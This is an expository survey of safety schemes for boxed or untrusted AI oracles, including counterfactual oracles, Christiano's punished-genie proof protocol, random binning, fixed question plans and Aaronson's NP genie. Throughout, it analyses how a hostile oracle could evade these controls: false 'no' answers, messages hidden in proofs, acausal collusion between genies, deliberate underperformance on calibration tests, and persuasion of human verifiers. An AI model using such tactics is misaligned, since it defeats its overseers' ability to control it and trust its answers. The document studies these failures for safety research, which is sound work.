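The score must be a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the answer 5 scores −25 either way, while the answer 0 scores −50 on average. The oracle therefore reports what it expects F to be in a world where nobody sees its prediction.

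Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. A small neural network had to predict the profit of a chosen company. If the prediction stayed hidden, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the public saw it, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones. For example, if a company would make 6 with the prediction hidden, the network would learn to predict 6, and publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 7.8.

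A network trained on the public cases could have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company. Publishing that forecast would make it true, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would score better on any measure of accuracy, and it would also have raised the company's profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about what happens once its forecasts are public, but it has no incentive to influence what happens.

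*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) equates the design with a form of ordinary machine learning in which a system keeps learning while in use, from a random sample of its cases. The operators must be able to settle the question without the oracle's help. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to try it after every erasure and report the result to the scoring system. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would keep to this rule. People ask questions because they want the answers, so they would probably ask again in other words.

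Rubi and Johannes also show that several counterfactual oracles can undo one another's protection. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own prediction will stay hidden and the other's will be public. With the numbers from the company simulation, an oracle that expects its rival to announce 6 will predict 7.8. A rival that expects 7.8 will predict 8.88, and the two predictions are consistent with each other only when both are 10.5. The oracles thus arrive at the self-fulfilling forecast that the design should have prevented, although neither tried to influence anything.

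Two such oracles with wider goals could trade favours. If each one's answer is erased 1% of the time, independently of the other's, then whenever the first oracle is about to earn a score, there is a 99% chance that people are reading the second one's answer. The second could use that answer to bring about whatever the first predicted, and the first could do the same in return. Each would lose by this only when both answers are erased. The trade works only if an answer can influence events that much, but a counterfactual oracle may write as much as it likes, so only its lack of motive prevents the trade.

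### Christiano's argument for an honest no

Paul Christiano combined a one-bit channel with rewards and punishments in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* His genie hates humanity but cares even more about its own fate, and the operators can either free it into another world or destroy it. In the more realistic version, an AI wants someone to press a reward button before anyone presses a punishment button. The operators commit to reading the verifier's verdict, destroying the AI and then pressing the matching button. Christiano thought giving an AI this goal would be far easier than giving it good values, because the goal is easy to state precisely.

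The verifier rules out a false yes, so a genie can lie only by answering no when it has found a proof. The operators can't tell that lie from an honest no, so they punish every no. A genie that has found a proof will be freed if it hands the proof over and destroyed if it doesn't, so it hands it over. A genie without a proof can't affect the verdict.

The scheme punishes genies even for honest failures. In the comments on the post, Jack noted that a genie told to find a one-bit proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no chance of surviving. But this harshness spares the operators from having to detect lies. Vladimir Nesov asked why they shouldn't just request the shortest proof in plain English, if the genies already had good reason to be honest. Christiano replied that punishing someone for lying requires knowing when they have lied. Another commenter, jimrandomh, added that the verifier already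 handles false proofs, and that the main danger was a correct proof the genie had chosen, from all the correct ones, for the harm it would do.

In this bargain, let r be the value of the reward to the genie and c the value it loses if punished. Let V be what the genie would gain if its silence helped some later AI to escape, and q the probability that this works. The genie does better by staying silent if qV is greater than r + c. Christiano saw that an AI might accept the punishment if it trusted an escaped successor to press its reward button many times afterwards. He therefore wanted the AI to care most about which button someone presses first, since nothing a successor does later can change that.

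### Why he withdrew it

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that the genies could cooperate without any contact. He appealed to timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. Each genie could predict that the others were in a similar position and would reach the same conclusion. They could cooperate even if their goals differed, as long as cooperation left all of them better off. Nesov suggested thinking of the genies as making one decision that fixes all their answers.

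According to nshepperd, the genies could all withhold harmless proofs and submit only a proof with a message hidden in it. The message would lead people to build an AI that served a compromise among the genies' goals. The genies would also need to agree on which proof to use, and jsteinhardt pointed out that they could all choose the first one in dictionary order that contained a harmful message. A participant called apophenia raised the basic difficulty that a genie can prove a yes but not a no, so it can choose some of the bits that leave the box by falsely answering no.

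Christiano at first maintained that the genies could talk to one another freely, because a genie that let itself be destroyed would lose what it valued most, and nothing the others did later could make up for it. jimrandomh agreed that this was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. He thought every genie preferred the outcome in which all of them were honest. To him, the weak point was the assumption about what the genies want, because an AI that took over the world might find a way to reverse its own punishment.

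This defence assumes that a genie decides after learning that it is the one who has to suffer. About two years later, Wei Dai questioned this assumption by pointing to a thought experiment in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. A machine that values only paperclips learns that a certain digit of pi is odd, which gives it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a machine that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple machine now asks for control, arguing that before either machine knew the digit, both would have wanted a deal in which whichever gained control handed it to the other. The deal would have given the paperclip machine an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. Wei Dai suggested that the genies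 might likewise commit themselves to cooperate before they start looking for proofs, when none of them knows whether it will win or lose.

A four-variable formula with exactly two solutions, 0111 and 1000, shows how much the timing of the decision matters. Suppose the operators put each question to a new genie, always try the value 0 first, and punish every "no" answer.

| Question | Honest genies | One false no at the start |
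|---|---|---|
| Can x₁ be 0? | Yes | No (false) |
| Can x₂ be 0? | No | Yes |
| Can x₃ be 0? | No | Yes |
| Can x₄ be 0? | No | Yes |
| Result | 0111, with three genies punished | 1000, with one genie punished |

The first genie has a solution and will submit it if it thinks only of itself. But if the four genies settle on a policy before they know their places in the queue, they will choose the false "no", because it cuts each one's risk of punishment from three in four to one in four. They would do this even if they didn't hate humanity or hope to escape, and a harsher punishment makes the false "no" more attractive. The operators could remove the advantage in this formula by tossing a coin each time to decide which value of x₁ to try first. This would not work for a formula where one value of x₁ leaves a single solution and the other leaves thousands, because genies on the branch with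 thousands of solutions rarely have to answer "no".

Christiano told Wei Dai that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work. In a note added to the post, he had already compared his reasoning to the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the second one. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes seems to be worth a thousand dollars more in every case. Yet players who take both get only a thousand dollars, while those who leave the second box get a million. Christiano didn't accept that a rational AI would always take both boxes, so he couldn't use similar reasoning to show that a genie would never sacrifice itself. In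 a second note, he wrote that the scheme failed completely and credited remarks by Wei Dai and by a participant called cousin_it, who had described scenarios in which a boxed AI reasons about the world outside its box and conspires with AIs it has never met.

None of the critics showed that real systems would coordinate in this way, and a system that cared only about its own button might well behave as Christiano hoped. But his scheme was supposed to be safe against an enemy far more intelligent than its operators, which required a proof of what such an agent would do. He acknowledged that nobody could supply one.

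### Steering by silence, and plans fixed in advance

An AI can therefore still give a false no. In the small formula with the solutions 010 and 101, one false no to the first question flips every digit of the result. Under Christiano's rules, the genies receive one punishment in the honest run and two in the manipulated run, so they can change the whole solution by accepting one extra punishment. An IP-oracle AI would have to prove each no, but where such proofs take too much work, the operators must again decide what the AI's silence means.

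Silences can also steer the operators' later choices. Over 8,000 questions, the pattern of answers and silences could carry up to a kilobyte of text. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* offers two countermeasures. The first is to run different AIs on problems of varying difficulty and modify or stop using any that seem to be holding back. An AI that proves hard theorems but fails on easy ones would look suspicious. According to the essay, this isn't fully safe unless people can reliably judge how difficult a question is, which is hardest for the questions that only the AI can answer.

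The second countermeasure is to decide in advance which question will follow each possible answer. For the 8-bit multiplier, the operators might first ask whether a circuit of at most 300 gates exists. If they hear nothing, they keep the design they already have. If the answer is yes, they ask about 250 gates, and the second answer determines which of the two sizes they extract. The plan has three possible endings, so the AI can convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits through all its silences together. The verifier blocks every false yes, so the AI can only push the operators back toward the design they would have used without it.

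A fixed plan turns the whole exchange into a low-bandwidth oracle whose list L consists of the plan's possible endings. The operators can inspect three endings, or even a thousand, and remove any they would regret. But a plan with 40 yes-or-no questions in which every answer leads somewhere different has about a trillion endings, too many to inspect. If the operators extract a solution bit by bit, every solution the AI could steer them to counts as an ending, so a fixed plan is most useful when they need only a yes or no.

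The drawback is that the people using the AI have to know beforehand what they will want to ask. Suppose an unexpected yes suggests a new line of research. If they follow it up, they give the AI back the influence that the plan took away, and if they ignore it, they waste what may be the most valuable answer. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* admits that this could be a severe handicap for people who can't work out on their own how to reach their goal.

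A fixed reporting time keeps the AI from sending information through the timing of its answers. But with Christiano's ten-minute limit, an answer found in a second is still held for ten minutes, and a proof that needs eleven minutes counts as a no. Operators may then want to allow more time when no answer comes. If they are willing to double the limit up to ten times, the AI can choose which of the 11 attempts will succeed, if any, and that choice conveys about 3.6 bits. Operators therefore have to plan any extensions from the beginning.

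### Random bins and a single well-placed bit

Operators can limit what an untrusted system can do when it answers by accepting only outputs that a random function puts in the first of m bins. Let S be the set of acceptable outputs and D the set of dangerous outputs in S. The probability that the first bin contains a dangerous output is at most |D|/m. The bin contains |S|/m acceptable outputs on average, and the probability that it contains none is less than m/|S|.

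The last bound requires only that the function assign any two outputs to bins independently. Random parity constraints of the kind Valiant and Vazirani used meet this condition, and k of them produce 2ᵏ bins. They are also short enough to write down, whereas a completely random function would need a separate entry for every possible output.

Using more bins excludes more dangerous outputs but also more useful ones. If the operators will tolerate a probability δ of admitting something dangerous and a probability η of being left with nothing, they can stay within both limits by choosing m between |D|/δ and η|S|. Such an m exists only if |D|/|S| is at most δη. If both probabilities are one in a thousand, at most one acceptable output in a million may be dangerous.

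For any interesting task, nobody knows how large S and D are. The essay that proposed the method suggests estimating S from easier problems with known solutions. To learn about D, the operators could request dangerous outputs, discard whatever came back, and see how many bins they could use before the oracle failed. But an oracle that deliberately underperforms on this test makes D look smaller than it is, and the operators will then use too few bins. Comparing several oracles would expose one that does this, but the essay concedes that the comparison would fail if all oracles above a certain level of ability followed the same policy of silence.

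If the bins leave N acceptable outputs, the oracle's choice among them conveys log₂ N bits, or slightly more if it may also give no output. A critic of the method argued that even one bit could be too much. In a variant of his cancer example, two popular databases would do the job equally well, but only one has the insecure default password. An oracle that always recommends that database makes a leak almost certain, and reviewers would find only sensible reasons for the choice. Another participant answered that an oracle with two outputs left can only pick between two complete plans that survived a random selection. It can't choose which detail to change, and both plans may use the same database.

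Writing the risk as a formula largely resolves the disagreement. Suppose a fraction q of all acceptable plans would lead to disaster, so a plan drawn at random carries a risk of q. An oracle that picks the worst of N randomly drawn plans causes disaster with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is at most Nq. When two plans are left, the oracle's choice raises a risk of 50% to 75%, and a risk of one in a million to about two in a million. More generally, k bits of free choice multiply the risk by at most 2ᵏ. One bit therefore adds substantial risk if ordinary plans are already dangerous, as the critic believed, but little if dangerous plans are very rare.

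### Asking several different systems

Operators could also try to make collusion difficult. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that they can do this without much trouble. It lists conditions that help a conspiracy, such as having a few similar participants who communicate freely and can watch one another's moves over many rounds. A conspiracy is more fragile if its members are numerous and diverse, have opposing goals, act only once, and know little about their circumstances, and if a single defection is enough to make it fail. The article adds that developers have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers.

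Christiano's procedure does badly on most of these counts. If the genies are copies of one system, they are as similar as participants can be. They can also infer some of one another's moves, because a genie asked "Is there a proof that begins with 0110?" can tell how the earlier ones answered. But the procedure does very well on defection, because a yes from any system settles the question once the verifier has checked the certificate. The operators could therefore put every question to five differently trained AIs, and a false no would require every AI that had found a certificate to withhold it.

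How much this helps depends on whether the AIs withhold certificates independently. If all five can find a certificate and each independently withholds it 10% of the time, all five will stay silent on only one such question in 100,000. If they withhold it on the same questions, the figure is still one in ten. The usual objection to such proposals is that very intelligent systems will notice that they all do better by cooperating, however the operators arrange the incentives. The article's conditions give reasons to expect less collusion but don't prove there will be none. Independence is a fair assumption for systems of modest ability with different training and different goals, but a poor one for systems that can predict one another accurately. On the hardest questions, perhaps only one of the five can find a certificate, so the answer will be no whenever that one withholds it.

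## Arguments about which questions would be worth asking

Most safeguards for an untrusted oracle limit its choices, and each limit also rules out something useful it could have done. Several critics accept that the most restricted designs might be safe but doubt that anybody has a question worth asking them. Much of this argument judges usefulness by a demanding standard, the pivotal act, which is a use of AI large enough to end the danger from other people's unsafe AI. An oracle could advance physics by decades without meeting that standard.

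### The provability-oracle dialogue

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky argues through two characters. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions is obviously safer, and Bob keeps finding flaws in her designs. Yudkowsky left the second half of the piece as an outline.

Bob first argues that the restriction gives up useful abilities. A genie, an AI that could act in the world and build advanced technology, might protect people from other AIs. An AI that only answers questions could do the same by explaining how to build a genie, but an oracle that immediately writes the code for a genie is no easier to make safe than the genie itself. Alice therefore has to show that her restrictions make the AI much safer.

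Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. She then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but he answers that it can still manipulate the people who read its replies. Even if nobody tells it about people, it may deduce a lot from its own code. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and controls their timing, and Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits.

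Alice replies that she would ask which of two policies is the better way out of the danger from AI, a question where one bit could matter enormously. But no program can check the answer, and Bob argues that the AI could coordinate with future AIs and name the policy that leads to a hostile one. Alice falls back again, to having the AI submit proofs of theorems chosen beforehand, from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier will output 0 or 1 and then be destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but complains that it is now useless.

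Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than people would in 200 years. Drawing on his experience at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, Bob replies that its researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He says Alice's box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month ahead.

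Her last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems, for example by sketching a framework for a safe AI and proving something about it. Bob refuses because the AI could hide a fatal flaw in the framework.

### Two premises about theorems

Bob's verdict combines two independent claims: that finding the right theorem is the hard part of the work, and that an AI allowed to propose theorems has a rich channel for influencing its operators.

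The first claim describes one field. Engineers often know precisely what a circuit must compute long before they know how to build it, so for them the hard part is the proof or the design. Pure mathematicians, too, have famous statements ready to submit, but a verdict alone may disappoint them. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without an account that people could read. Romero (2026) observed in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that people therefore knew the hypothesis was true but not how or why.

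Bob also relies on the pivotal standard. He dismisses two centuries of mathematical progress as one more contribution to a big pool, but by that standard most inventions in history would also count as useless. Someone who expects no single act to end the danger from AI has less reason to apply it.

The second claim is a matter of degree. An AI that may state any theorem in up to 1,000 characters has up to 8,000 bits to fill as it likes. If people write 1,000 conjectures and the AI submits the proofs it can find, its only choice is which proofs to withhold. A simple program could also generate the conjectures, so that they would not depend on the AI or on the operators' limited imagination. Most of the results would be dull, though, and nobody has a formal test for an interesting theorem. With such a test, the operators could ask for the first provable statement in dictionary order that passes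 it, and the AI would have no choice to exploit. The second claim is therefore strongest where the first is true, because the operators then need the AI's judgement.

### The box as a solver

A commenter on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* points out that the oracle is equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. "Does this statement have a proof of at most a million symbols?" is an NP question, so a program can translate it into a SAT formula.

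The limit on proof length is essential. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains that a perfect black box for provability without this limit would amount to a halting oracle, since the record of a halting program's run gives a proof that it halts. No AI could match that, so a SAT solver is a more realistic comparison.

A commenter thought it mattered little whether the box hands over the satisfying assignment. If the AI always does its best, the operators can extract a solution by asking repeated questions, and if it sometimes declines to answer, it can cause trouble even with one bit. On this view, Alice's box also looks more useful, because it can deliver designs for circuits and programs as well as verdicts on theorems. Bob can restate his objection and keep most of it, because somebody still has to write the specification that a design must satisfy.

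*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* reaches the same conclusion on grounds of efficiency. Its first design reports only that a statement is proved, disproved or abandoned, and the operators shut the AI down if it gives up more than 1% of the time. The essay argues that this is far too inefficient, because each run of a superhuman AI yields at most one bit, and that others will have built unrestricted systems before the design becomes practical. The 1% rule would make the problem worse, because an honest AI would often fail on open problems. To avoid having to shut it down, the operators could ask only questions they already expected it to settle.

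The essay's second design returns whole solutions and is meant to keep the AI from knowing what they are for. The operators translate each problem into a puzzle about whether two networks of points and lines are identical apart from their labels, shuffle the labels at random, and unscramble the AI's answer afterwards. An AI that cannot recognise the problem cannot easily choose a harmful solution to it. This puzzle is a poor choice because nobody has shown that it can express every NP problem, but finding a copy of one network inside another would work. A more serious weakness, acknowledged in the essay, is that a large problem may contain recognisable material, such as an encyclopedia, that a very capable AI could use to undo the disguise. This matters because the most useful questions are often the ones that contain the most detail about the world.

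### What a yes, a canonical solution and a free choice tell a designer

One reader of *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* objected that a "yes" about a molecular machine would prove only that the design problem can be solved, and that solving it might still be extremely hard. The reply was that operators can extract the design if the AI also proves its "no" answers.

A designer wants a chip that sorts four numbers using only comparators. A comparator connects two wires and puts the smaller of their numbers on the wire with the lower label. There are six possible comparators, named by the wires they connect: 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34. The designer already has a circuit with six comparators in a row and asks whether five are enough. The verifier can test any candidate circuit on all 24 possible orders of four different numbers.

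The designer can rule out four comparators without help. Each comparator either swaps its two numbers or leaves them, so four comparators can rearrange the numbers in at most 2⁴ = 16 ways. The four numbers can start in 24 orders, so the comparators must rearrange at least two of those orders in the same way, which leaves at least one of them unsorted.

The verifier releases a yes for five comparators. The designer now knows that the present circuit has one comparator more than the minimum of five, but not how to connect the five. For a circuit this small, an ordinary computer can quickly find the connections by testing all 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of five comparators. A circuit with 12 wires and 39 comparators has about 10⁷¹ possible sequences, so a yes would tell the designer that the search is worth continuing but leave nearly all of it to do.

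The canonical solution is a finished design. With the comparators in the order listed above, the first working sequence in dictionary order is 12, 34, 13, 24, 23. If the numbers arrive as 4, 3, 2, 1, the five steps produce:

1. 3, 4, 2, 1
2. 3, 4, 1, 2
3. 1, 4, 3, 2
4. 1, 2, 3, 4
5. 1, 2, 3, 4, since the last comparator has nothing to swap

If the AI can freely choose a solution, it can give any of the 12 sequences that work, so its choice carries about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12). The 12 sequences describe three different circuits, each written in four ways. Two of the circuits connect only wires that are at most two places apart. The third (14, 23, 12, 34, 23) has a connection that runs across the whole chip.

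| Answer | What the designer gains | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Verified yes | Five comparators are enough | Whether to answer |
| Canonical solution | One working circuit, fixed by the rule | Whether to answer, if it must prove each no |
| Freely chosen solution | One working circuit, possibly the most suitable | Which of the 12 sequences to give |

Suppose long connections slow the chip down and the designer forgot to say so. A helpful AI with a free choice would avoid the third circuit, and a hostile one would choose it. The dictionary rule picks a good circuit here, but only by luck. Insisting on canonical solutions therefore makes a helpful AI less useful, because it can no longer make up for what its operators left out of the specification.

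The safety of a question also depends on the language in which the AI writes its solution. A sequence of comparators can only sort numbers, well or badly. *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* considers asking for an ordinary sorting program, with a proof that it sorts, and warns that the program might sort correctly and also do something catastrophic.

### When one proof would be enough

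In a later discussion, from late 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to work out which abilities make an AI dangerous. Ngo thought that systems could become very good at understanding the world without becoming much like agents. Yudkowsky said he would work on theorem-proving AI himself if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world: "I would pivot there!"

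His reason was that a superhuman prover might not have to be an agent. People prove theorems by pursuing goals, such as a lemma they need for a larger result. A machine might instead combine a huge store of shallow patterns, learned by playing against itself, with an outer program that directs the search. In remarks that *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* reprints, he used the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, as an example of a theorem only mildly beyond human reach. He could imagine such a system proving it without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure that it would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

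Scientific problems looked more dangerous to him on three counts:

- People have to understand and judge the solutions, whereas a program can check a proof.
- The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it models that world.
- It may have to design experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects.

Ngo replied that modelling the world comes in degrees. He said that some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and that particle collider data is very different from what a body sees and hears. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only analysed data it hadn't helped produce might be less dangerous than an active scientist. But he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this ability, and he argued that building a safe system is easy if it doesn't have to be capable of saving the world.

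The discussion keeps the dialogue's conclusion but shifts its emphasis. Yudkowsky's main complaint about theorem-proving AI was that nobody knew which theorem to have it prove, not that it would be unsafe, and Ngo did not suggest one. Ngo expected the first systems near human level to create great wealth and many scientific advances, but he was unsure what a pivotal act would look like. His expectation is a reason to value a restricted oracle for ordinary benefits, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who expected less than five years between such systems and ones that could destroy the world.

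In March 2022, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and other researchers took questions online in a session that MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) had announced. One participant still hoped for a useful theorem, for instance that some method of optimisation never creates another optimiser that works against its purpose. A proof of the theorem could also supply the method.

The replies focused on how to write the theorem down. Suppose a procedure takes a description of what each possible action leads to and returns an action. It is easy to state that, given a correct description, the procedure always picks an action that scores at least 0.5 on some scale. Producing the description is hard, because it requires a model of the world coarse enough to use, a way to calculate what follows from each action, and a way to score the results. Anyone who had all this would already have done most of the work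 of building a safe AI and would barely need the prover.

Another reply raised the problem of how to state that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. It may be possible to state the part about the strawberries, but "without destroying the world" covers everything people would mind losing. This is a strong argument against waiting for a theorem that an AI is safe, but a weaker one against narrower theorems. One of the replies conceded that a much simpler statement might be enough, but added that nobody had found one or seemed close.

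### Proposed questions and their specifications

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists possible uses and assesses whether each is feasible and would be pivotal. Designing software and hardware to a specification is "pretty clearly possible", but probably not pivotal. Finding better components for AI systems is also probably possible but not pivotal. Designing molecular machines would clearly be pivotal, but the essay leaves open whether anyone can specify them. It expresses similar uncertainty about searching for AI models that people can understand, which might be pivotal if one of these models could then be trusted with larger tasks.

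The uses that look feasible don't meet the standard because, according to the essay, nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions people most want to ask. It adds that the feasible uses could bring their owner wealth and power, and news of them would probably draw more investment into making AI more capable.

Logan Zoellner's *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* suggests 20 more, ranging from a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about repeatedly halving and tripling numbers, to the existence of God. Zoellner's imagined oracle accepts problems stated about as loosely as those in a mathematics competition and turns them into formal specifications itself. Several readers objected that this assumes the hard part is already solved. A theorem prover normally starts from a formal statement, and a system that could write one for most of the list would have to do far more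 than prove theorems.

Sorting the proposals by the state of their specifications separates them better than sorting by subject.

| Request | Specification today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of the Collatz conjecture | Complete | A use for the result |
| A circuit or chip that computes a given function | Complete for the function | Any unstated needs, such as heat or cost |
| A trading rule that does best on past prices | Complete for the past | A link to future prices |
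| An image generator that never reproduces its training images | Complete for exact copies | A definition of a near copy |
| A molecular machine | Partial, through the laws of physics | A formal account of its task and surroundings |
| An AI model that people can understand | Partial, through a measure of error | A definition of "understandable" |
| A helpful, harmless and honest chatbot | None that people agree on | Definitions of all three words |

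One critic thought the chatbot was the only item on Zoellner's list that looked like a real research plan, provided someone first formalised the three words, probably in a less satisfying form than people would like. Zoellner would have guessed that the Collatz conjecture was the easiest to formalise. For an ordinary prover, Zoellner was clearly right, since the conjecture is already a short formal statement. But the critic seems to have wanted something that would help with AI safety, and few requests are both easy to state and useful for that.

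A precise request can also be out of reach. Zoellner asks for an encryption method that no future AI can break. One commenter suggested the one-time pad, which is unbreakable but needs a secret key as long as all the messages combined. Proving that no efficient program can break some method with short keys would also prove that P and NP are different, which remains an open problem.

Zoellner defines an AI as aligned if simulated copies of everyone alive, given unlimited time to study the world it had created, would agree that it was aligned. Nobody could run this simulation, though the definition sounds exact. A commenter doubted that the definition would be adequate even in principle, because human memory is finite, and people whose minds had been enlarged enough to judge might no longer share our values.

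Zoellner accepted much of the criticism. The list was meant to refute the claim that provers would not help with alignment at all, and Zoellner estimated that only two or three items were practical with systems built before AI transforms the world. Those few items are enough to refute the claim, but they fall far short of a pivotal act.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use the same kind of theorem more ambitiously. With proofs that machines and infrastructure are safe, people could trust protected machines to design and carry out safe actions. This would meet Yudkowsky's standard if it worked, but without a specification of a safe action, it belongs near the bottom of the table.

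*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to get around the missing theorem by earning money. Its "Math AI" would solve formally defined problems in fields such as finance, nuclear energy, theoretical chemistry and materials science, and earn perhaps $100 billion or more. The owners would use the income to build an international organisation that monitors dangerous AI research, persuades people to stop it and supports bans. The essay gives the annual budgets of the US National Security Agency and the CIA as $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund an organisation as large as both combined for four years.

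No single answer has to be pivotal under this plan. A commenter said the plan is really two plans, one for getting rich and one for using the money, and that many capable people already work on the first. The commenter thought persuading a billionaire or a government to pay would be quicker than waiting for the AI, and the essay's author agreed that this might be the likelier route. The author also expected trouble with the final step, enforcing a ban, where extra theorems would not help much, and had spent much less time on it.

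The essay suggests that people who know both mathematics and some practical field could write specifications before a strong prover exists. This suggestion is useful even if the essay's other ideas fail. Few people do this work because it has little value until the prover arrives. If specifications are the bottleneck, writing them is the part of the problem that doesn't require a safe AI.

### Questions scored by later events

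A question does not need a formal specification if somebody can score the answer afterwards. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask two kinds of oracle: the counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list. Entrants had to explain how the oracle would receive its score by the end of a fixed period.

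Many suggestions failed these conditions. One entrant wanted to ask a low-bandwidth oracle which global risk people neglect, and another suggestion was to have it propose the most important question. Neither included a list of permitted answers. Thinking of things to want from an oracle was much easier than putting them in a form it could safely accept.

Armstrong announced the winners about a year later in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* The $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle went to Wei Dai, who suggested, among other things, having it predict the best posts that would appear on an AI alignment forum. When an erasure hid the oracle's answer, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would score the prediction by its similarity to the posts readers rated highest. The rest of the time, researchers could read the predicted posts immediately. Armstrong found that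 the best entries of this kind sped up difficult human work by showing what people would have achieved on their own. Such questions can't produce anything that people could not have produced in the same period, which makes them both safer and less powerful than asking for the best possible idea.

Even so, a participant called cousin_it won $150 for finding a flaw. Suppose each oracle predicts what people will write a year later, and what they write may quote the next year's oracle. Ten such predictions in a row reach ten years ahead. If a hostile AI has taken over by then in the world the oracles are predicting, the last oracle will accurately predict the hostile AI's words, and the earlier predictions will carry them back to the present, even if none of the oracles has a bad motive. The participants agreed on a fix in which people stop using oracles after an erasure for the period the hidden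 prediction covers, so that the predicted world contains no later oracle to pass a message back.

Wei Dai and William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S proposed giving the oracle a plan for a safe AI and having it choose from a list of possible lines of criticism. People would reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful than a random one. Wei Dai proposed having the oracle name a place to look for evidence of a serious crime. In another entry, he applied the same idea to software, where the oracle would name a line in a program and a type of error for experts to look for. With a million lines and four types of error, the answer would carry about 22 bits. It would save the experts a great deal of reading, and they could check whether the error was there.

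### The NP genie and the people who check

Scott Aaronson's 2018 post *The NP genie* imagines a genie that may respond only by pointing to ordinary evidence that makes the answer clear to every competent person who examines it, in at most 1,000 characters of plain English. Aaronson would ask where to find the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where to point a radio telescope for irrefutable evidence of extraterrestrial life, and what sketch of an argument would let experts settle whether P equals NP. None of these questions has a formal specification, so people would have to check the answers by searching the location, making the observation or working through the argument.

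Lou Scheffer, one of the post's readers, guessed that such a genie would save only about 50 years in mathematics and science, because checking a result takes much of the technology needed to discover it. Someone who learned the structure of DNA in 1900 could not have confirmed it, because X-ray crystallography began only in 1912. He thought the genie would be most valuable where the search is enormous but the check needs only simple tools, as with finding buried manuscripts. Even there, people must know what would count as success. Ernest Davis asked how anybody would verify that a box dug out of the ground was the Ark of the Covenant.

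Aaronson ended the discussion somewhat disappointed. His only constraint was that people could verify the answer, but many commenters ignored it and treated the genie as able to answer anything, asking about consciousness, free will and the best moral theory. One reader suggested assuming in such exercises that the genie tosses a hidden coin and may lie if it lands tails. Anyone choosing a question would then have to plan how to check the answer before hearing it, as the user of an untrusted oracle must do anyway.

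Noah Stephens-Davidowitz raised the most serious objection, that people are poor verifiers. If they ask for a plan to stop climate change, the genie can only search for a plan they expect to work, which may not be one that does. This problem grows as the search widens. Suppose there are ten good plans and a million bad ones, and expert reviewers wrongly approve only one bad plan in a thousand. A thousand bad plans then pass review along with the ten good ones. A genie that picked at random among the approved plans would pick a bad one 99% of the time, even with no wish to deceive, and a hostile genie could pick a bad one every time.

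Some readers unintentionally illustrated the point with their own questions. One asked what to say or show to a given person to convince them of a given claim, and another wanted a message that would make a politician resign. These are valid questions for the genie, because anyone can check the answers by trying them. Persuasion is one of the few tasks involving people where success is easy to recognise, so an oracle that has to satisfy human judges would be well suited to finding arguments that persuade them, whether or not the arguments are sound.

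As a partial remedy, Stephens-Davidowitz suggested that once the genie has named a plan, people could ask whether any argument would convince them that the plan is a really bad idea. This gives the critic the last word, much as debate does, and would expose any unsound plan whose faults people can recognise when pointed out. It would not expose faults that they could not follow, and a persuasive enough critic could talk them out of a sound plan. He also suggested asking for a fusion power plant design, with limits on efficiency and safety, as a less vague request than a climate plan, but thought that the same problem remained. Even with these techniques, he suspected that a hostile oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia.

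## Experiments with trained provers, verifiers and advisers

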